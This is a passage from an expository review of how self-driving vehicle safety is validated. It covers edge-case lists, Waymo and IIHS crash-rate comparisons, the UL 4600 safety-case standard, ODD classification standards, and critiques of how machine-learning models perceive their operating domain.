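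This improves on a bare checklist because each scenario comes with a way to tell whether the vehicle passed. But there are still too many scenarios to manage. If each of the six layers had only ten settings, the 21 behaviors would produce 21 million scenarios. Shinde and colleagues know of no published metric for how much of the possible scenarios a set of tests covers, and they leave their own proposed score for future work. They also cite research that found a persistent gap between the number of scenarios needed statistically and the number that computers can run.

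Cars will therefore meet some combinations for the first time on public roads. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* recommends that the operator have a way to limit the danger when this occurs, and that the engineers use what happened to improve the system.

### Could crash rates replace the lists?

Developers may not need to list the combinations. Every mile on a public road tests some combination, and the most common ones get the most tests. If driverless cars crash much less often than people over enough miles, they must be handling most of what they meet, including things nobody listed.

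This objection has become stronger since 2019. Koopman (2023) told San Francisco's county transportation authority that 5 million miles of testing was far too little, and that proving the cars saved lives would take more than 100 million. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that, over more than 220 million of those miles, the company found its cars had 94% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers.

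The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), using crash reports that companies had to file with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. The reports include small scrapes that most drivers would never mention to the police, so the researchers read the descriptions and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, 22% met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 64 of those reportable crashes, over about 50 million miles.

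That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same places and years, according to Smart Cities Dive. The real difference may be larger, because the human figure includes only crashes that police recorded, and people fail to report about half of their crashes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also reports an 81% reduction in crashes with injuries. The institute's president, David Harkey, concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

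Koopman disputes how much such results show. He expects it to take years to learn how safe robotaxis are at scale, and he thinks Waymo's claims are overstated. His objections in 2026 included the rarity of deaths, software changes and the move to new cities.

Deaths are so rare that even Waymo's mileage is weak evidence about them. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. By chance, it could easily have had one or five. In 2016 RAND, a research institute, calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that aerospace researchers had published related work almost 25 years before RAND. Serious injuries are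 more common than deaths, so the evidence about them is firmer.

The software also changes while the miles accumulate. An August 2025 update led Waymo cars to drive off too early from stopped school buses. The IIHS data end in 2024, so even millions of safe miles with an earlier version could not have revealed that fault.

Results from one city may not apply to another. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample there was small. The study has no rate for any other company because only Waymo published its driverless mileage.

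An average can also hide a car's complete failure to handle one situation. At the IIHS rates, the illustrative fleet that drives 250 million miles a year would have 320 crashes, while human drivers would have 1,015 over the same distance. If the fleet also crashed every time it met the event that occurs once in 10 million miles, it would have 25 more crashes, for a total of 345, still 66% fewer than human drivers.

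Accepting 25 extra crashes to avoid hundreds is right if the only aim is to reduce the total, but the developers could avoid those 25 as well if they knew about the event. The public may also not accept the extra crashes. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* describes a hypothetical case in which a robotaxi hits a child on a sled in a crosswalk because nobody had trained it for that "rare edge case". Good statistics would do little to reassure people who had seen a picture of the crash.

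Crash rates also come too late for the decision Koopman and Fratrik were writing about. A company must decide whether a car is ready before the car has driven millions of miles without a driver, and must decide again with each major update. Waymo calls its crash data "retrospective validation" and says it judges readiness through its safety case.

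## From checklist to safety case: UL 4600 and later standards

Koopman and Fratrik hoped that the industry would extend the lists in their four-page paper into a public master list. The closest thing to one is UL 4600, a safety standard for vehicles that operate without human supervision. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American standards organization, published the 281-page first edition on 1 April 2020, fourteen months after the workshop.

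### How the paper is connected to the standard

At SAFECOMP 2019, a computer safety conference, Koopman and Fratrik joined Uma Ferrell and Michael Wagner in proposing a safety standard for fully autonomous vehicles. They cited the workshop paper and wrote that their approach was the basis for the initial draft of UL 4600. Koopman was the standard's lead technical contributor, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. Fratrik also promoted the standard, and the slides by Fratrik and Nneji (2020) come from a talk they gave to a mining safety group that October.

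The 2019 lists and the standard probably both draw on what the same small group had learned from its projects. The citation does not prove that the drafters turned each entry in the lists into a requirement, and UL's interest in a standard is older than the paper. Wagner, the head of Edge Case Research, spoke at a UL event on 26 April 2018, a month after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Afterward a UL manager began discussing a standard with him.

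UL 4600 and the paper overlap in part. According to Mobility Engineering Technology, the standard covers lightning striking a moving vehicle, which is also on the paper's list of faults. But the scope statement in UL (2023) also describes a fire scene with burning debris, small explosions and traffic signals without power, and the paper's 2019 lists include neither fires nor power cuts.

### What developers have to argue

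Koopman described the aim of UL 4600 by saying, "We're standardizing the safety case." A company may use any sensors and software it likes, but it must explain in a prescribed way why the result is acceptably safe. Each clause of the standard sets a requirement for that explanation. Under the clause come prompt elements, which name things the safety case should consider. Lee and Ihm (2021), in *Evaluation Standard for Safety of Autonomous Cars*, describe four grades of prompt:

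| Grade | What developers must do |
|---|---|
| Mandatory | Follow it to the letter |
| Required | Follow it to the letter, unless the nature of the vehicle makes that impossible; then they may change it and explain why |
| Highly recommended | Follow it where possible, though they may leave it out in some cases |
| Recommended | Preferably follow it, but they are free not to |

Other entries warn of common mistakes in safety arguments or explain how to judge whether a safety case conforms. Lee and Ihm's examples of what the standard covers include tunnel fires, rain in the desert, and a developer's claim that car washes will keep the cameras clean.

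A vehicle does not have to handle every situation that a prompt names. One of UL's examples is a car that arrives first at an open farm field used for overflow parking at an event. The field has no lane markings or positioning beacons, parts of it are impossible to drive on, cows and hay bales are scattered at random, and nobody is directing the parking. If the developers include such fields in the ODD, their safety case has to show that the car can park there with acceptable risk. They may instead exclude them, but they have to say so, because UL 4600 does not assume by default that a vehicle will have marked lanes and other structure around it.

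UL 4600's default requires developers to make an argument about unstructured places unless they have excluded them, so if they forget the farm field, an assessor can find the gap in the safety case. Under the permissive assumption that Shakeri described, by contrast, the car may drive in any condition missing from the specification.

Excluding something creates further work, as it did for Koopman and Fratrik. According to UL, anyone who excludes a prompt element must argue that the exclusion itself does not create unacceptable risk. Suppose the hospital shuttle's developers exclude unpaved roads without lane markings. They can argue that the map and a geofence keep the shuttle off those roads, but a paved street also loses its markings during resurfacing, when it may still be open to traffic. The developers must therefore argue that they will learn of such roadworks quickly.

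In UL's example for snow, the developers first argue that the vehicle can end its trip by stopping in its lane even if snow falls without warning. They then argue, with evidence, that snow is so rare where the vehicle operates that the extra danger from occasional stops in the lane is acceptable. This second argument is the kind of rigorous justification that Koopman and Fratrik demanded before developers dismiss something as improbable.

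### Who checks the argument

UL 4600 sets no pass mark for safety, such as a maximum number of crashes per million miles. As Koopman and Widen explain, whoever writes the safety case has to define what "safe" means for a vehicle and then show that the vehicle meets that definition. The standard does not cover how much risk society should accept. Two companies could therefore both conform to it even if their cars crashed at quite different rates.

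This makes the assessor important. In the 2019 proposal, Koopman, Fratrik and their co-authors called for an external assessment, partly to capture lessons and partly for transparency. The standard requires less. According to Koopman's unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021), the assessor must be independent but may work for the same company as the development team. The assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts on the development team judge its technical substance. The company does not have to publish any of this, and Koopman told Mobility Engineering Technology that when an assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room."

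This kind of audit is well suited to finding omissions, which were Koopman and Fratrik's original worry. It is less suited to finding weak arguments about hazards the developers did consider, as Waymo's engineers did with floods and school buses. The secrecy also makes a shared master list harder to build, since companies cannot learn from each other's safety cases if they never see them.

The standard has a similar gap in its treatment of people. UL expects developers to identify what humans contribute to safety, but it does not specify how to ensure that people in non-driving roles perform them correctly. A safety case for Waymo's cars should have to mention that they rely on remote assistants, one of whom gave a wrong answer about the Austin school bus, but the standard would offer little help in preventing such errors.

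Conformance is voluntary. UL Standards & Engagement, the nonprofit that now publishes UL 4600, acknowledges that companies may use the standard as guidance instead of seeking certification. The nonprofit notes that Waymo and Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks, refer to UL 4600 in documents about their safety cases, which is a weaker commitment than conforming to it.

Lee and Ihm suggest a legal reason to take the standard seriously. In most countries, including South Korea, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the science of the time could not have revealed a defect. Many lawyers accept strict compliance with safety standards as such proof. A published list of hazards could also hurt a manufacturer, because it would have difficulty arguing that a danger listed in the prompts was unforeseeable.

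### Learning from experience

UL 4600 provides for two kinds of feedback. A company must track its vehicles' safety performance indicators after launch, which are measurements that show whether the claims in the safety case still hold. For example, the shuttle's developers might claim that it brakes hard for no reason at most once in 10,000 miles. If the logs show twice that rate, the claim is false, and the developers must correct the shuttle or the argument.

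The standard is also supposed to change as the industry learns. Koopman's FAQ from 2021 expected an update every year or two, and at first UL kept to that. The second edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), appeared on 15 March 2022 with revised requirements for hazards, sensors and object tracking. The third followed on 17 March 2023 and added examples for trucks, as UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes. In June 2026 the American National Standards Institute's online store still listed that edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), as the most recent, although robotaxi companies had learned a good deal about school buses, power cuts and floods since its publication.

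### Open lists and fixed hierarchies

The 2019 lists are loosely worded. If the shuttle's developers allow "light rain", one engineer may think of drizzle and another of a steady shower. Several organizations have tried to remove this ambiguity by standardizing the vocabulary of ODDs. The British standards body BSI published a classification called PAS 1883 in 2020, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) followed with ISO 34503 in 2023.

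ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023) arranges conditions in a hierarchy, with fixed features such as road types, junctions and signs in one part and changing ones such as weather, light and other traffic in another. It also sets out how to write statements that include a condition, exclude it or allow it only in certain circumstances, and it calls for objective boundaries. The shuttle's developers could then replace "light rain" with a rainfall rate in millimeters per hour, which a weather station can measure and a computer can check.

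OpenODD, a format from the standards association ASAM, has similar aims. Its concept paper calls for measurable, verifiable ODD descriptions that people and machines can read and companies can exchange. Such descriptions let software compare an ODD with a set of tests. *Towards the definition of metrics for the assessment of operational design domains* (2023) covers such measurements, including some that combine an ODD with a collection of validation scenarios.

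A precise format is most useful once developers know what to put in it. The Pittsburgh left turn fits less easily than rainfall because the turn's frequency depends on the driver, the intersection and perhaps the hour. Developers who start from the hierarchy may also overlook things that have no place in it. ISO 34503 covers conditions inside the vehicle only in an annex that sets no requirements, whereas Koopman and Fratrik's longest list covers faults and system limitations. They could list a car wash, a half-filled tanker and a change of owner without deciding how to measure them.

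A classification made for one setting may fit another badly. Castellanos-Ardila, Punnekkat and colleagues found that an existing ODD specification for automated driving could not adequately describe underground mines, so they devised a separate one. Both ISO and ASAM allow extensions, but someone first has to notice that an attribute is missing. An open list can help with this, and developers can then record the missing attribute in the formal language.

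Koopman told Urgent Communications, in the article *ODD collaboration needed for autonomous-vehicle safety*, that "one true set" of ODD definitions is a long way off because different people worry about different things. City officials, for example, care about snow but don't know whether it matters to a particular car, he said.

The University of York's guidance on assuring autonomous systems uses the two approaches together. Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, reproduces Koopman and Fratrik's eight ODD factors beside two detailed hierarchies, one by Thorn and colleagues and one from the University of Waterloo. The Waterloo scheme is detailed enough to describe cloud cover separately from other weather. Hawkins singles out the 2019 list for explicitly including infrastructure and communications. He recommends comparing an ODD with all such published lists to catch known issues,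 though none can guarantee completeness. He also suggests starting with a coarse description and adding detail only where it affects the vehicle.

That is close to the use Koopman and Fratrik intended, but Hawkins takes only the ODD factors and omits the other three lists because the guidance concerns the operating environment. A developer who relied on this page alone would consider rain and road surfaces but would not see them listed with dirty cameras and lane changes. Koopman and Fratrik were worried about such combinations.

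Regulators have also made the ODD part of binding rules. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that can keep their lane on a motorway while a driver remains ready to take over. Its definition of the ODD lists environment, geography, time of day, traffic, infrastructure, speed and weather, and ends with "other conditions", much as NHTSA's list ended with "other domain constraints". The regulation also sets some outer limits, such as allowing use only on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. When a car reaches the edge of its ODD, it asks the driver to take control, which an empty robotaxi cannot do.

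### Does the model see the same domain?

These lists and hierarchies describe the world in human terms. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that this is a mistake when the system contains machine learning. A learned model receives arrays of numbers, and the boundary between the inputs it handles well and badly may not follow human categories such as rain, fog, buses and pedestrians. For example, the model may work well in fog that makes driving hard for a person, but misclassify a picture that no person would misread.

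In their example, YOLOv5, a widely used image-recognition model, labeled street art on a building as a bus. They also cite the Tempe crash, in which Uber's system kept changing its classification of a woman pushing a bicycle and lost track of where she was heading. They think more detailed ODDs and more training data would at best "plug a few more holes" and at worst give developers false confidence from having covered every item in a description that doesn't match how the model classifies objects.

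Ryan and McDermid propose that developers begin with a human description of the operating domain, use it to design the model, and then probe the finished model to find where it works. Safety engineers would compare the described domain with the one in which the model works and look for ways to make the gaps harmless, for example by adding a second sensor. They would retrain the model only if a gap was dangerous and they had no better remedy. They would also use what they learned to monitor the car on the road, so that the car could detect when it had left the domain in which the model works.

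The proposal has difficulties, most of which Ryan and McDermid acknowledge. Somebody has to translate the model's internal boundaries into terms a safety engineer can use. Developers must decide whether a momentary departure from the domain matters. Each retraining may move the boundaries, and engineers would then have to repeat their analysis and perhaps change the design. Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible the approach is, and they report no trial of it.

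Their criticism of human-made lists is sound even if the remedy does not work. Koopman and Widen give a similar example. A model trained on too few images of people in yellow may not recognize a construction worker in yellow as a construction worker, or even as a person. "Construction crews" is on the 2019 list, so a careful developer would test for them. But if every worker in the tests wore orange, the developer would tick the entry without learning of the problem.

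Prompts can partly address this objection. Koopman and Fratrik listed biased training data and temporary classification failures, and UL 4600 covers the effects of incomplete or biased data, so developers using these lists have reason to examine the model as well as the road. But finding out that the trouble lies with yellow clothing takes experiments on the model itself. Ryan and McDermid's method also requires the human-written list, both as a starting point for the design and to judge which of the model's gaps are dangerous.

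### When nobody can fully describe the environment

Koopman later doubted that anyone can fully describe a vehicle's environment, and that doubt is harder to resolve with a list of prompts. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* also warns that completely defining the operating context may be intractable for a system in a complex, open world.

In his February 2025 talk, Koopman illustrated the problem with a robotaxi that crashed into an articulated bus, which has a pivot in the middle. Koopman and Widen explain that the robotaxi's software had been tracking the front half of the bus and ignored the back half, which the robotaxi hit. Any sensible description of a city's traffic would include buses, but to foresee this crash the developers would also have had to think of a bus that bends and how their tracking software would treat its two halves.

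Koopman and Widen worry more about what they call a heavy-tailed distribution, in which many different hazards each occur very rarely. Suppose there are 10,000 such hazards, and a car meets each one on average once in a billion miles. It would then meet one of them every 100,000 miles. A developer who drove 10 million test miles would see about 100 of them. Correcting all 100 would leave 9,900 and reduce the overall rate by only 1%.

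These numbers are invented, but they show why checklists and testing before launch may not be enough, and why Koopman and Widen emphasize feedback. A fleet driving 250 million miles a year would encounter about 2,200 of the 10,000 hazards in its first year. If the engineers corrected each one after the first encounter, they would make far more progress than they had before launch. But the first encounter may injure someone. Koopman and Widen say UL 4600 has better provisions for this than ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise without any component failing. Both allow for improvement after launch, but ISO 21448 is based on the presumption that developers can reduce the risk to a reasonable level before the first release, while UL 4600 makes room for considerable remaining uncertainty.

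UL 4600 defines a safety case in terms of a "given environment", but in practice it already covers more than that, since its snow example requires an argument about weather outside the ODD. Koopman and Widen still want to change the wording because they expect companies that want to comply cheaply to choose the most convenient reading of any definition. A company could read this one as permission to say nothing about conditions outside the ODD.

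Koopman and Widen would instead build the safety case around constraints on the vehicle's behavior. They say, for example, that a robotaxi should pull out of the travel lanes when a fire truck with its lights and siren on is nearby, even if the software detects no risk of a collision. They also say it should avoid a road where an earlier robotaxi has become stuck. These rules apply whatever caused the emergency or blockage, so developers do not need to foresee every cause. The second rule might have kept some Waymo cars from joining the queues during San Francisco's power cut.

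Lists are still needed with constraints. Someone must think of each constraint and of the people it should protect. The car must also recognize when a constraint applies. If its model has learned to treat yellow emergency tape as harmless plastic, a rule against entering emergency scenes will not stop the car.
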